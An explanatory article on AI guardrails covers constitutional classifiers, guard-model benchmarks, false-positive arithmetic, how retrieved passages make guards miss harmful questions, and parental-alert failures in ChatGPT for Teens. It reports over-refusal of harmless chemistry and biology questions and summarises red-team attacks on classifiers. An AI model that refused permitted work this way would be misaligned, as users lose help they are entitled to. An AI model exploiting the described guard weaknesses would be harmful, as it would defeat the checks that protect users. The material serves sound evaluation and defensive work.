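The simplest guardrail is a list of blocked words or patterns. If the appliance company blocked every message containing "toxic gas", it would turn away a customer asking whether mixing bleach and descaler makes toxic gas, and it would miss harmful questions phrased differently.

Guard models such as Llama Guard check the whole message against a fixed list of categories. According to *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), a report on a newer guard model, earlier open guard models have roughly 9 to 14 categories. The report notes that a label such as "cyber" covers both attacking a computer and defending it.

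Dialogue rules set out the topics and steps that a conversation may include, and toolkits such as Nvidia's NeMo Guardrails support them. For example, the assistant might have to ask for an order number before it discusses a refund.

| Guardrail | Basis for the decision | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word and pattern rules | Listed words or patterns | Fast, cheap and easy to inspect | Ignore meaning |
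| Fixed-category guard model | Examples labelled by category | Recognises many phrasings | Categories may not suit the product |
| Dialogue rules | Permitted topics and steps | Keep an assistant to its tasks | Somebody must foresee the conversations |
| Constitutional classifier | Examples generated from written rules | Developers can revise the rules and retrain | Needs a great deal of generated text |

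### From written rules to training examples

The "constitution" is a list, written in ordinary English, of forbidden and allowed content. The version for chemical weapons forbids content about obtaining, producing and dispersing tightly restricted chemicals, and allows content about household chemicals, cooking and school chemistry. It also allows counterfeiting and phishing, because this classifier was meant to detect only chemical weapons content, so a reply that passes it may still be harmful in some other way.

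A language model without refusal training then writes questions for each entry on the list, along with harmful and harmless replies. Another model removes accidental refusals because they would be misleading examples of harmful text. Software creates variants of the examples by translating them, rephrasing them and applying known attack techniques. The developers also add ordinary harmless questions and replies from contractors.

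The examples of allowed content improved the detection of attacks by more than 40%, even though they contain no attacks. The improvement follows from how operators use a classifier. The classifier produces a score, and the operator chooses a threshold above which the software blocks the text. Sharma and colleagues chose the thresholds that caught the most attacks within certain limits on false positives. If a classifier gives school chemistry a high score, the threshold has to be high to stay within those limits, and more attacks pass below it.

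### Scoring a reply while the model writes it

The input classifier is a fine-tuned language model. The software inserts the conversation into a template containing the rules and a question about whether the conversation is harmful. The classifier then produces a verdict by predicting the next words.

The output classifier has to keep up with a reply that the user is already reading. After each token *t*, it estimates *p*ₜ, the probability that the complete reply will be harmful. If *p*ₜ exceeds the threshold, the software stops the reply. Training minimises

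λ · *L*ₗₘ − Σ [*y* log *p*ₜ + (1 − *y*) log(1 − *p*ₜ)],

summed over the tokens. Here *y* is 1 for a harmful reply and 0 for a harmless one. *L*ₗₘ is the ordinary loss for predicting the next token, which helps prevent overfitting, and λ sets its weight. For a harmful reply, an estimate of 0.9 adds a penalty of about 0.1 and an estimate of 0.1 adds 2.3.

The software cannot take back a decision to stop, so one high score determines what happens to the rest of the reply. To reflect this, the researchers gradually moved from the current score to the highest score so far:

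*p*ₜ = (1 − ω) · σ(*z*ₜ) + ω · max σ(*z*ᵤ) for *u* ≤ *t*

*z*ₜ is the classifier's raw output, σ converts it into a number between 0 and 1, and ω rises from 0 to 1 over the first three-quarters of training. If training used only the highest score from the start, it could be unstable, because only one token in each reply would influence the weights.

A reply can reveal something harmful before the classifier stops it. To measure this, Sharma and colleagues took about 10,000 replies to attacks. If the output classifier flagged a reply, they cut it off at the point where the classifier would have intervened. A judge model found harmful information in 117 of the shortened replies, or about 1.2% of the attempts. The surrounding software can also fail. In an early test, a bug let users receive up to 128 more tokens after the classifier had flagged a reply.

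### Two systems, two sets of results

The paper's main results come from two systems. The first was a prototype that Anthropic invited 405 people to attack, offering up to $15,000 for a single method of getting answers to ten weapons questions. An estimated 183 people actively took part and spent more than 3,000 hours. None of their 113 reports contained answers to all ten questions with at least half the detail that an unprotected model would give. However, the prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary Claude traffic, which made it unusable as a product.

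The second system used smaller classifiers, a longer list of allowed content and new thresholds. In an automated test, it blocked 95% of attacks based on ten chemical weapons questions, compared with 14% for the same Claude model without classifiers. On 5,000 real conversations, the classifiers raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 more refusals. They increased the amount of computation by 23.7%.

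The 3,000 hours of human testing therefore apply to the prototype, while the low refusal rate applies to its successor. Sharma and colleagues tested the improved method on a sample of the testers' prompts, and it blocked more of them than the prototype did. But this comparison favours the newer system, because the testers wrote those prompts to defeat the prototype. The 95% figure covers only deliberate attacks that worked on a model without safety training, not harmful messages in general.

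Most of the extra cost came from reading prompts. In the traffic used for the cost estimate, the average prompt had 19,323 tokens and the average reply had 607, so about 97% of the text the classifiers read was input. Retrieval makes prompts longer, so checking them costs more.

### False positives in chemistry

The average increase in refusals is small, but chemists would see a larger one. The classifiers wrongly flagged 1.50% of the chemistry questions in MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exam questions, and 26.05% of those in GPQA, which are at graduate level. The model itself refused 3.6% of chemistry questions from real chatbot users, and the classifiers blocked another 3.4%.

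Sharma and colleagues suggest that the classifiers were too weak at advanced chemistry to distinguish legitimate questions from dangerous ones. As evidence, they report that larger classifiers generally flagged fewer harmless questions at the same robustness against attacks. But they fixed robustness at only 20% for this comparison, so it doesn't show how large a classifier would have to be to reach the main test's 95% robustness with few false positives.

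### When harmful messages are rare

Even a low false-positive rate can produce mostly wrong flags. Suppose that one message in 10,000 is harmful, and that a filter catches 95% of harmful messages and wrongly flags 0.5% of harmless ones. A million messages then contain 100 harmful ones, and the filter flags

100 × 0.95 = 95 harmful messages and

999,900 × 0.005 ≈ 5,000 harmless messages.

Only 1.9% of the flags are correct. In general, with π for the share of messages that are harmful, *r* for recall and *f* for the false-positive rate,

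precision = π*r* / (π*r* + (1 − π)*f*).

Raising recall to 100% would add only five correct flags, while halving the false-positive rate would remove 2,500 wrong ones. If the appliance company received 10,000 messages a month, this filter would block about 50 innocent customers for each harmful message.

A slower, more accurate classifier can recheck the flagged messages before the software blocks anything. Suppose it confirms 95% of the harmful ones and wrongly confirms 2% of the harmless ones. This reduces the wrong blocks from 5,000 to 100, but lets through about five of the 95 harmful messages that were flagged.

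Since a flag now leads only to a second check, the operator can lower the first stage's threshold. Suppose the first stage then catches 99% of harmful messages and flags 5% of harmless ones. Many of the additional flagged messages would be easy to clear, so suppose the second stage wrongly confirms only 0.3% of the harmless messages it receives.

| Filter | Messages rechecked | Harmful blocked | Harmless blocked | Correct share of blocks |
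|---|---|---|---|---|
| One stage | 0 | 95 | 5,000 | 1.9% |
| Strict first stage, then recheck | 5,095 | 90 | 100 | 47% |
| Lenient first stage, then recheck | 50,094 | 94 | 150 | 39% |

"Strict" here means the first stage flags few messages, and "lenient" means it flags many. The last version catches almost as many harmful messages as the single filter but wrongly blocks 3% as many messages. The more compute-intensive classifier runs on about 5% of the traffic.

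### The 2026 successor

Anthropic's newer system follows the same principle. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, made the first stage very cheap by using numbers that the chatbot computes anyway. These intermediate results are called activations. With **a**ₜ for the activations at token *t*, a linear probe computes

*p*ₜ = σ(**w** · **a**ₜ + *b*),

where training sets **w** and *b*. The system averages the score over neighbouring tokens so that one unusual word does not trigger a flag. For a model of 27 billion weights, a probe needs about 377,000 operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a separate classifier of 4 billion weights.

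If the probe's score is high enough, a fine-tuned Claude Haiku 4.5 checks the exchange. This second classifier reads the reply together with the question, because the meaning of one can depend on the other. The final score is a weighted average of the two raw scores, 55% probe and 45% classifier. The two tend to make different mistakes, so the combination works better than either alone.

The researchers ran the system on Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic throughout December 2025. The probe sent about 5.5% of the traffic to the second stage, and the full system flagged 0.05%. They also compared it with earlier designs, including their own version of the 2025 system:

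| Design | Computing cost relative to the 2025 design | Share of real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100% | 0.073% |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 150% | 0.038% |
| Two stages, without a probe | 27.8% | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier | 3.5% | 0.050% |

Anthropic summarised the improvement as an 87% drop in refusals of harmless queries, with about 1% additional computation. The 87% comes from comparing 0.05% with the 0.38% in the 2025 paper. But the two figures come from different traffic, and the older one is a share of conversations rather than queries. Compared with the 0.073% in the table, the drop is only about a third, and two of the intermediate designs had even lower refusal rates. The reduction in computation is more convincing, since 3.5% of the original 23.7% is close to 1%.

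Testers occasionally got past each version, but the rate of serious successes fell from 0.019 per 1,000 attempts with the older design to 0.005 with the final one. The final rate is based on a single success.

When harmful queries are rare, most refusals can be wrong even at these low refusal rates. A refusal rate of 0.05% means 500 refusals per million queries. If only 100 of the million queries were harmful, at least 400 refusals would be wrong.

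The probe also makes this guardrail depend more on the model than most guardrails do. The probe needs access to the model's activations, which a company that rents a model usually does not have, and a probe trained on one model does not work on another. Quantizing the model changes its activations, so a developer would then have to retest the probe.

### Safeguards on current Claude models

Anthropic's classifiers now cover more than weapons. *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*, a help page for Fable 5 and 5.1, lists offensive hacking techniques, much of advanced biology, some AI development and attempts to copy the model by training on its outputs. In the Claude apps, a flagged request normally goes to a less capable Opus model, and the user sees a notice. The classifiers check everything the model reads, including files and web search results, so a retrieved page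 can cause a switch. Anthropic describes the same practice for Opus 5 and 5.5.

The first version of the classifier for Fable 5 was extremely cautious. Understanding AI's *Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen* reports that in June 2026 the question "What is protein?" triggered a switch. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the company deliberately blocked almost all biology questions so that it could release the model while still refining the classifier. Anthropic uses the term "safety margin" for requests that are probably harmless but that it blocks as a precaution. It also set a larger margin for hacking with Fable 5 than with earlier models.

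Whether such a margin is reasonable depends on how much harm each kind of error does, as it did for the threshold for abstaining. In the example with one harmful message in 10,000, the single filter made about 53 wrong flags for every correct one. That would be acceptable if missing a harmful message were more than 53 times as bad as a wrong flag, which is easy to believe for biological weapons. Wrong flags also do less harm if the system switches to another model instead of refusing, but they still do some. One company founder told Axios that the interventions were part of the reason his users wanted to rely less on Claude (*Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards*, 2026).

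In August 2026 Anthropic rewrote the biology constitution to describe harmless uses in more detail, then generated new examples and retrained the classifier. Biology-related switches fell by about 85% in its tests. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Fable 5.2, released in November, had about 55% fewer blocks than Fable 5.1 in early testing. Blocks fell by about 60% for cybersecurity and 40% for biology, and Anthropic considers the safeguards as robust as before. However, when Anthropic re-released Fable 5, it added a classifier that flagged more harmless coding requests.

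A percentage reduction does not show how many harmless requests the classifiers still block. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* quotes a statement from Fable 5's launch that more than 95% of sessions involved no switch. This gives a rough starting point of up to 5% of sessions, which is much more than 0.05%. But a session can contain many requests, and the newer classifiers cover far more subjects.

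### A guaranteed limit on false positives

An operator may want to limit false positives before putting a filter into service. Bista, Jadhav and colleagues (2026), in *ConformalGuard*, tested a statistical method for this on email filters. The operator first collects *n* messages known to be harmless and has the classifier score them. For a new message *x* with score *s*(*x*), the software computes

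*p*(*x*) = (1 + number of harmless examples scoring at least *s*(*x*)) / (*n* + 1)

and flags the message if *p*(*x*) is at or below the chosen limit. With 2,000 examples and a limit of 1%, it flags a message only if at most 19 of the examples scored as high or higher. If a new harmless message comes from the same source as the examples, its score is equally likely to take any of the 2,001 places in the ranking. Its chance of being among the top 20 is therefore just under 1%.

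The researchers compared this with the usual practice of choosing a threshold on one set of labelled emails and hoping that it works on the next. The aim was again to flag at most 1% of legitimate emails:

| Classifier | False positives, usual threshold | False positives, new method | Recall, usual threshold | Recall, new method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, fine-tuned | 0.8% | 0.6% | 99.6% | 99.5% |
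| Claude Sonnet 4 | 4.0% | 0.8% | 93.8% | 87.5% |
| GPT-4o | 1.5% | 0.1% | 88.7% | 56.4% |

The method kept all three classifiers within the limit, but GPT-4o missed almost half of the unwanted emails. It had given only ten different scores to the collection, so many emails shared each score and the threshold could not separate them. Averaging three runs with some randomness produced finer scores and raised its recall to 73.2%, with false positives at 0.5%.

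The guarantee covers only the average rate at which harmless messages get flagged. The filter could still miss every harmful message, and most of its flags could be wrong. If one message in 10,000 is harmful, a million messages include 100 harmful ones, and a filter that stays within a 1% limit can still wrongly flag about 10,000 harmless ones.

The limit also does not apply to each group of users separately. If 1% of harmless messages were advanced chemistry questions and the filter flagged 26% of them, this would add only 0.26 percentage points to the overall rate, so the operator could still meet the limit while the filter worked badly for chemists.

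New messages also have to resemble the examples. When Bista and colleagues set the threshold for BERT with one collection of legitimate emails and tested it on another, the false-positive rate was 2.1%, twice the limit. Even when new messages do resemble the examples, a small set can produce a poor threshold by chance, so the researchers recommend at least 1,000 examples. The operator must also repeat the procedure after any change to the classifier or its prompt. The researchers did not test chatbot messages, but the mathematics applies to any classifier that produces a score.

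### HaloGuard, an open version

The weights of Anthropic's classifiers are not public. In July 2026, the company Astroware released *HaloGuard 1.0*, which offers open classifiers built on the same idea, in sizes of 0.8 and 4 billion weights. HaloGuard's constitution has 46 policies, 29 for harmful content and 17 for harmless content, divided into 2,940 subcategories.

For every harmful subcategory, the developers generated harmless counterparts with the same topic and similar vocabulary but a different purpose. For example, the counterpart to a request to write a deceptive email from a bank might be a request to teach staff how to recognise one. Since the word "bank" appears in both, the classifier has to learn the difference in purpose. The developers also included harmful and harmless examples in each of 46 languages, so that the classifier would not learn to treat any language as suspicious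 in itself.

Across seven public tests, the smaller model had an average F1 of 90.9%, better than open guard models more than 30 times its size. It wrongly flagged 4.3% of harmless prompts and missed 9.5% of harmful ones. The larger model had an F1 of 92.0% and wrongly flagged 3.5% of harmless prompts. The developers reviewed the remaining errors and attribute most of the apparent misses to wrong labels in the tests, though an outside reviewer might not fully agree.

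A false-positive rate of 4.3% would mean 43,000 wrong flags per million harmless messages. The appliance company might see far fewer, because questions about dishwashers are probably easier to classify than the borderline prompts in such tests. It could measure its own rate by running the small model on past customer messages that staff have confirmed as harmless, and use the same messages to set a threshold with Bista's method. It would still need another guardrail for the replies, because this release of HaloGuard checks only what the user writes.

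## Guardrails tested on new prompts, retrieved documents and long conversations

HaloGuard's scores, like most published scores for guard models, come from public collections of prompts. People who train guard models can download these collections, so a high score may not carry over to new customer messages. In a real product, a guard may receive retrieved documents or a long conversation along with the message.

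### Public prompts and new ones

*Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) tested ten open guard models on 1,445 prompts, of which 1,300 came from public collections and 145 were new. Alibaba's Qwen3Guard-8B, the best guard on the public prompts, was 91.0% accurate on them but 33.8% accurate on the new ones.

Accuracy is a poor measure for this comparison, because about 62% of the public prompts were harmful but 93% of the new ones were. A guard that rarely flags anything does well on harmless prompts and badly on harmful ones, so its accuracy falls on the new set even if its behaviour stays the same. The last two columns below therefore give the estimated share of harmful prompts that each guard caught. The estimates come from Young's figures and assume that each guard classified the ten harmless new prompts as accurately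 as other harmless ones. His comparison covers nine of the ten guards.

| Guard | Accuracy, public | Accuracy, new | Harmful caught, public | Harmful caught, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 91.0% | 33.8% | 91% | 30% |
| WildGuard-7B | 87.1% | 41.5% | 85% | 38% |
| Granite-Guardian-3.3-8B | 84.8% | 46.9% | 83% | 44% |
| ShieldGemma-2B | 66.2% | 27.6% | 49% | 23% |
| Nemotron-Safety-8B | 64.8% | 24.1% | 49% | 19% |
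| LlamaGuard-3-1B | 60.9% | 51.0% | 59% | 50% |
| ShieldGemma-9B | 57.5% | 29.7% | 33% | 25% |
| Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B | 56.2% | 49.7% | 50% | 48% |
| LlamaGuard-3-8B | 51.1% | 24.8% | 22% | 19% |

LlamaGuard-3-8B lost half its accuracy, mostly because the mix of prompts differed between the two sets. It caught almost the same share of harmful prompts in both. The mix does not explain most of Qwen3Guard's drop, which is also far larger than the margin of error of about eight percentage points on 145 prompts.

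Young argues that companies should choose guards mainly by how little their performance drops on new prompts, which favours Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B. But a small drop matters little if the guard performed poorly to begin with. Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B caught only about half of the harmful prompts, whether new or public, and mishandled a third of the harmless ones. The larger Granite-Guardian-3.3-8B caught nearly as many of the new harmful prompts and far more of the public ones, and it mishandled only 12% of the harmless ones.

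### Contamination and other explanations

Young suspects contamination, meaning that a guard's training data contained the test prompts or close copies of them. The guard can then label a prompt correctly because it has memorized it. *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* (2026), a report on another guard, describes a case in which the developers found that the training data overlapped with one category of a public test. The guard caught 99.6% of the prompts in that category and 78.4% of the 9,000 others. The category may also have been easier, and it raised the overall rate by only two percentage points because it made up about a tenth of the test.

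A guard's score can also be inflated on public prompts that were not in its training data. Collections differ in style, and many contain only harmful or only harmless prompts, so a classifier can infer the label by recognising the collection. Fomin (2026) measured this effect with 18 datasets in *When Benchmarks Lie*. He trained linear probes, which need little compute and are also used in Anthropic's newer system, and tested them in two ways. In the usual test, the training and test prompts came from the same datasets. In the other, he trained on all but one dataset, tested on the one left out, and repeated this for each dataset.

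Using activations from a Llama model, the probe had a 99.6% chance of ranking a random malicious prompt above a random harmless one in the usual test, but only a 91.2% chance on datasets it had not trained on. Across four models, the gap between the two results ranged from 8.0 to 16.5 points. A separate classifier could identify which dataset a prompt came from 96.6% of the time, so the probe could have relied on differences between the datasets rather than on whether a prompt was malicious.

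Some of the gap in Young's test may also come from his labels. Many of his new prompts look harmless. One asks which household chemicals people should never mix, and another asks a shop to accept a late return after a death in the family. Young counted almost all the prompts in these groups as ones a guard should block. Annotators agreed closely on the labels, but a guard whose categories cover violence, weapons and self-harm wouldn't be expected to flag a request for a late return.

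Young acknowledges that his data cannot prove contamination. New prompts as direct as the public ones would help to separate the explanations, because a guard that had only memorised the public prompts would miss many of the new ones, while a guard that did poorly only when a prompt's purpose was unclear would catch them. But only ten of the 145 new prompts were direct requests for dangerous material.

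The choice of public prompts can also make the same guard appear too lax or too strict. In Young's test, Google's two ShieldGemma guards let through about 95% of the harmless prompts but caught fewer than half of the harmful ones. *TRACE* (2026), a benchmark of 18 guards, found instead that the ShieldGemma models wrongly flagged harmless text much more often than they missed harmful text.

The wording of a guard's instructions can change its score. Young tried seven versions on the same prompts, and ShieldGemma-2B's accuracy ranged from 48.6% to 69.3%, while Qwen3Guard's varied by only one point. Two guards sometimes answered the prompt as a chatbot would instead of classifying it. Nemotron-Safety-8B did this in 13.6% of its replies and Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B in 11.1%. Software that looks for the word "safe" or "unsafe" needs a rule for such replies, and the cautious rule is to block the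 message.

### Harmless documents in the guard's prompt

If new instructions can change a guard's labels, other text in its prompt might too. She and colleagues tested this by adding Wikipedia passages to the prompts of three versions of Llama Guard and the two gpt-oss models, which they instructed to act as guards. Each guard labelled 6,795 harmful questions twice, once alone and once with the five passages that BM25 ranked highest. For the output test, eight chat models wrote 54,179 replies, and each guard labelled each reply with and without the passages next to the question.

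A flip is a case in which the two labels differ. With *g* for the guard, *x* for the question and *x*′ for the question with passages,

flip rate = (number of questions with *g*(*x*) ≠ *g*(*x*′)) / (number of questions).

For output guards, the flip rate compares *g*(*x*, *y*) with *g*(*x*′, *y*), keeping the reply *y* the same. This doesn't require correct labels, so a company can calculate it by running its guard twice on its own logs. But the flip rate does not measure accuracy, since a guard that labels everything safe has a flip rate of zero.

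| | Input guards | Output guards |
|---|---|---|
| Average flip rate | 10.9% | 8.4% |
| Range across the five guards | 3% to 24% | 5% to 15% |
| Flips from right to wrong | 72% | 64% |

All the questions were harmful, so the researchers knew the correct label for the input guards. For the output guards, they checked 150 flips by hand, 30 for each guard.

The averages hide large differences. Llama Guard 4 had the highest flip rate as an input guard, 24%, and about 90% of its flips were from right to wrong. The passages therefore made it miss roughly

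24% × (0.90 − 0.10) ≈ 19%

more of all the harmful questions. As an output guard, however, it was the most stable of the three Llama Guards. The smaller gpt-oss model was the second most stable input guard and the least stable output guard. In the hand-checked sample, most of Llama Guard 3's flips were corrections. A result for one guard in one position is thus a poor guide to another.

The passages tended to push input guards towards the label "safe". She and colleagues showed this with 1,569 harmless questions that sound sensitive. About 14% of the labels flipped, but only a third of those flips were from right to wrong, so the guards raised fewer false alarms with passages than without. The effect resembles raising the guard's threshold. The researchers suggest that guards may associate informative, encyclopedic text with safe content, or may default to "safe" when the input is complicated.

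A single passage caused most of the flips. As an output guard, the smaller gpt-oss model had a flip rate of 12.4% with one passage and 15.5% with eight, and the other output guards' rates changed less. But the number of passages could affect the direction of the flips. For Llama Guard 4 as an input guard, the share of flips that went from right to wrong rose from 55% with one passage to 95% with ten.

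The relevance of the retrieved passages had a modest effect on flips. For four of the five output guards, random passages caused 1.4 to 2.6 percentage points fewer flips than relevant ones. When used as input guards, three models flipped less often with random passages and two flipped more often. Replacing BM25 with an embedding retriever reduced the flips, but many remained.

She and colleagues tried two remedies. They first had the larger gpt-oss model reason longer before giving a label. This lowered its flip rate by about 0.5 points for inputs and 1.5 points for outputs, but took more computation. The smaller model often ran out of tokens while reasoning and gave no label in about 20% of cases. They then instructed the guards to ignore retrieved passages and judge only the question or the reply. Flip rates fell for all five output guards and three of the five input guards. But for four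 of the input guards, a larger share of the remaining flips went from right to wrong.

### Whether a guard should see the documents

The simplest way to avoid these flips is to leave the documents out of the guard's prompt. The appliance company can have its input guard check the customer's question before the retriever runs, because a page about dishwashers doesn't help determine whether the question is harmful. The output guard can check the reply together with the original question.

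This arrangement fails when the harmful part is in the document. If a customer uploads a file and writes "translate this", the request is meaningless without the file. A web page may also contain instructions that somebody planted for the model to follow. A check for unsupported claims also needs the documents. Separate checks cover most of these cases. The company can check its own pages once, when it adds them to the collection, and check uploaded files and web pages as they arrive. Each guard then receives only one kind of text, and the company can measure that guard's errors on it.

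A harmless question and a harmless document can together lead to a harmful reply, as happened when chat models repurposed safe Wikipedia passages. Checking the question and the document separately would miss this, but the output guard can detect the harm because it has to appear in the reply.

Checking replies also avoids blocking exchanges that would have ended safely. In *Who Judges the Judges?*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026) put 538 Chinese prompts on risky subjects to four large models without guardrails. Depending on the model, 0.9% to 3.4% of the replies were unsafe, so an input guard that blocked every prompt would have blocked at least 96% of them unnecessarily. On disguised versions of the same prompts, 12% to 30% of the replies were unsafe, so checking replies mattered much more. Of the seven guard models tested on those replies, none both caught the most unsafe ones and wrongly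 flagged the fewest safe ones.

### Risk that builds up over a conversation

A guard can often do without retrieved documents, but it cannot always do without the earlier messages. Mishra, Chukkapalli and Naik (2026), in *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems*, give a formal definition of the problem. Let *t*₁ … *t*ₙ be the turns of a conversation, each consisting of a message and a reply. Risk accumulates if three conditions hold:

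- the conversation as a whole violates the policy;
- every turn scores below the threshold when a guard checks it alone, so max *g*(*t*ᵢ) < τ;
- a guard *G* that also uses the earlier turns reaches its own threshold at some point, so *G*(*t*ᵢ | *t*₁ … *t*ᵢ₋₁) ≥ θ.

The last condition excludes harm that nobody could detect even from the full conversation.

An invented example shows how weak signs add up. Suppose that 2% of a chatbot's teenage users have an eating disorder, and that they are three times as likely as other users to mention skipping lunch. That remark alone raises the probability of a disorder from 2% to about 6%. Now suppose the same user also mentions dizziness at sports practice, frequent weighing and avoiding family dinners, and that each remark carries the same weight. If the remarks are independent, the odds become

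(2 / 98) × 3⁴ ≈ 1.65,

which is a probability of 62%. A guard that checks each message alone never gets past 6%. Real remarks overlap, so the true figure would be lower, but the difference would still be large.

Long conversations also produce more false alarms. If a guard wrongly flags 0.5% of harmless messages, a harmless chat of 200 messages has a 63% chance of at least one flag. A service that notified a parent at the first flag would alarm many families needlessly, so its operator has a reason to wait for more evidence, although waiting delays the alert when a teenager is in danger.

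Giving a guard the whole transcript helps, at least on short conversations. Mishra, Chukkapalli and Naik tested this on 972 conversations with three user messages each. A version of Qwen3Guard with only 0.6 billion weights ranked a harmful conversation above a harmless one 99.7% of the time, compared with 69.5% for a small version of Llama Guard 3. The harmful and harmless conversations came from different collections, so differences in style may have made the task easier, as in Fomin's experiment. The conversations were also short, and a teenager might send far more than three messages in an hour.

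### The test of ChatGPT for Teens

A November 2025 report from Stanford Medicine and the non-profit Common Sense Media found that chatbots' handling of teenagers' mental health problems "degraded dramatically" in longer conversations, according to Harrison Dupré's *Report Finds That Leading Chatbots Are a Disaster for Teens*. In August 2026 OpenAI launched a version of its chatbot for users aged 13 to 17. It promised stronger protections in *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), including alerts to parents in some high-risk situations.

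Common Sense Media's *ChatGPT for Teens*, published that October, describes the new version as a set of settings, prompts, classifiers and interface features, not a separate model. Testers posing as teenagers sent ChatGPT more than 4,000 prompts, about half before the launch and half after.

Some of ChatGPT's safeguards worked. It refused explicit sexual roleplay throughout the test and generally did not provide self-harm methods or plans for restricting food. Clinicians judged much of what it wrote to be sound.

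Referrals to help were less reliable. Child psychiatrists had decided in advance that 201 of the 390 mental health prompts should get a referral. The table shows how often the replies to those prompts included each kind of help.

| Reply included | Before launch | After launch |
|---|---|---|
| A crisis hotline | 33% | 23% |
| A specific kind of professional | 68% | 58% |
| A general medical resource | 46% | 37% |
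| At least one of these | 77% | 74% |
| Advice to talk to a trusted adult | 87% | 94% |

The fall from 77% to 74% is about six prompts, and random variation between replies could explain it. The fall in hotline referrals is harder to attribute to chance, especially for depression, where the share dropped from 63% to 3%. For suicide and self-harm, it dropped from 88% to 77%. Referrals for substance use improved. ChatGPT also offered crisis resources for 27 of 30 prompts about attention deficit disorder that needed none.

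Parental alerts did worse. The testers opened more than a dozen new accounts, linked each to a parent's account, and explicitly discussed suicide, self-harm or disordered eating for anywhere from under five minutes to an hour. No parent's account received an alert. In other tests, which lasted weeks, Common Sense Media received four alerts. The two before the launch came three hours and three days after the first serious disclosure, while the two after the launch came within an hour.

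OpenAI objected that alerts start working only some hours after the accounts are linked. It told Marketplace, in *ChatGPT for Teens' safeguards don't work, risk assessment finds* (2026), that most of the testing might have ended before the controls were active, so the test would not establish whether alerts work as designed. It also disputed that the testing reflected how the safeguards work in practice. According to Engadget's *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk*, OpenAI also mentioned a technical issue as a possible cause of delay. Tom Siegel, who led the test, replied in KJZZ's *ChatGPT for Teens has special safeguards* that several accounts had passed the activation period and still produced no alerts. The OpenAI Foundation partly funds the institute that ran the test, according to the Los Angeles Times' *ChatGPT’s teen safeguards failed to alert parents during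 suicide conversations, report finds*.

The objection weakens the result but does not invalidate it. Parents were not told to wait three hours, and OpenAI updated its help page only after it reviewed the draft report. But "several" accounts are too few for a precise estimate. If four had been active, a system that sends alerts half the time would have sent no alert for any of the four in 6% of such tests.

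Common Sense Media infers that alerts depend more on an account's history than on the severity of a message. That is possible, but the accounts that produced alerts had probably also been linked for longer. The alert emails shown in the report also came from a paid account, whereas the new accounts were free. The testers were explicit from the first few exchanges, so checking single messages should have been enough, and the missing alerts are not an example of accumulating risk.

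### The model and the layer around it

The alerts to parents come entirely from the layer OpenAI added around the model. The system has to flag a conversation, which an OpenAI employee then reviews, according to Engadget, before the software notifies the parent. When no alert arrives, an outsider can't tell whether the system missed the conversation, the reviewer dismissed it or the notification failed.

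Refusals and referrals appear in the reply itself, so the dispute about linked accounts does not affect them. They may come from the model's training, its instructions for teenage users or a classifier that intervened. The model may also have changed between the two rounds of testing, as Common Sense Media acknowledges, so the new teen settings may not have caused the fall in referrals. OpenAI could test whether they did by running the same model with and without those settings.

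In one test, testers using ChatGPT accounts registered to 19-year-olds wrote that they were 13. The model's replies acknowledged the age, but the guardrail layer never switched on the teen protections.

A safeguard can also miss part of a user's session if the session spans several chats. In nearly 2,000 prompts after the launch, testers saw only two reminders to take a break, both in chats of more than 150 messages. Three-hour sessions spread over several chats produced none. The software apparently measures the length of each chat separately, so opening a new one resets the count. A guard that reads only the current chat would also miss warning signs from earlier ones.

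The table sorts common tasks for guardrails by whether the text contains enough information for a decision.

| | Task | Evidence or example |
|---|---|---|
| Catch well | Direct requests similar to the training examples | Qwen3Guard caught about 91% of Young's public harmful prompts |
| Catch well | A narrow subject with detailed written rules | Anthropic's 2025 classifiers blocked 95% of attacks in an automated test on chemical weapons |
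| Catch at a price | Harmful prompts in a mixed set | In *TRACE*, PolyGuard-8B missed 9.6% of harmful prompts and wrongly flagged 9.1% of harmless ones |
| Catch at a price | Harm inside retrieved documents | The guard has to read the documents, which can change its label for the question |
| Catch at a price | Warning signs spread over one conversation | The guard has to read the whole transcript, which takes more computation |
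| Cannot judge from the text alone | Intent | A worried parent and a poisoner can ask the same question about household chemicals |
| Cannot judge from the text alone | Facts outside the conversation | The user's real age, or whether a guarantee page is still current |
| Cannot judge from the text alone | Harmless pieces of a harmful whole | The other pieces are in separate chats, accounts or services |

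## Fifty-one model versions compared for quality and refusal

Unlike retrieval and guardrails, quantization changes a model's weights. It rounds most of them, usually so that the model fits on a cheaper machine. People who publish quantized copies often check only whether the copy still writes and reasons well. An experiment from June 2026 measured quality and refusals on the same copies to see whether a quality check can replace a safety test.

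### Rounding a group of weights

A bit is a single 0 or 1, so *b* bits can represent 2ᵇ different values. The number of bits also determines how much memory the weights occupy. For a model with 7 billion weights:

| Bits per weight | Possible values | Memory |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 65,536 | 14 GB |
| 8 | 256 | 7 GB |
| 4 | 16 | 3.5 GB |

Sixteen values are too few for a whole model, so the software splits the weights into groups, often of 32 or 128, and chooses sixteen values for each group. For this it stores a scale *s*, which is the distance between neighbouring values, and in many formats an offset *z*, which moves the values to where the group's weights lie. Kurt (2026), in *Which Quantization Should I Use?*, gives the formula for rounding a weight *w*:

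*q* = clip(round(*w* / *s*) + *z*)

*ŵ* = *s* · (*q* − *z*)

The file stores the whole number *q*, which runs from 0 to 15 at 4 bits, and the model computes with *ŵ*. The clip function replaces any result outside that range with the nearest endpoint.

Suppose the weights in a group range from −0.7 to 0.8. Sixteen values have 15 gaps between them, so *s* = 1.5 / 15 = 0.1, and *z* = 7. A weight of 0.234 divided by the scale is 2.34, which rounds to 2, and adding the offset gives *q* = 9. The model then uses 0.1 × (9 − 7) = 0.2, an error of −0.034. No weight in this group can be off by more than 0.05.

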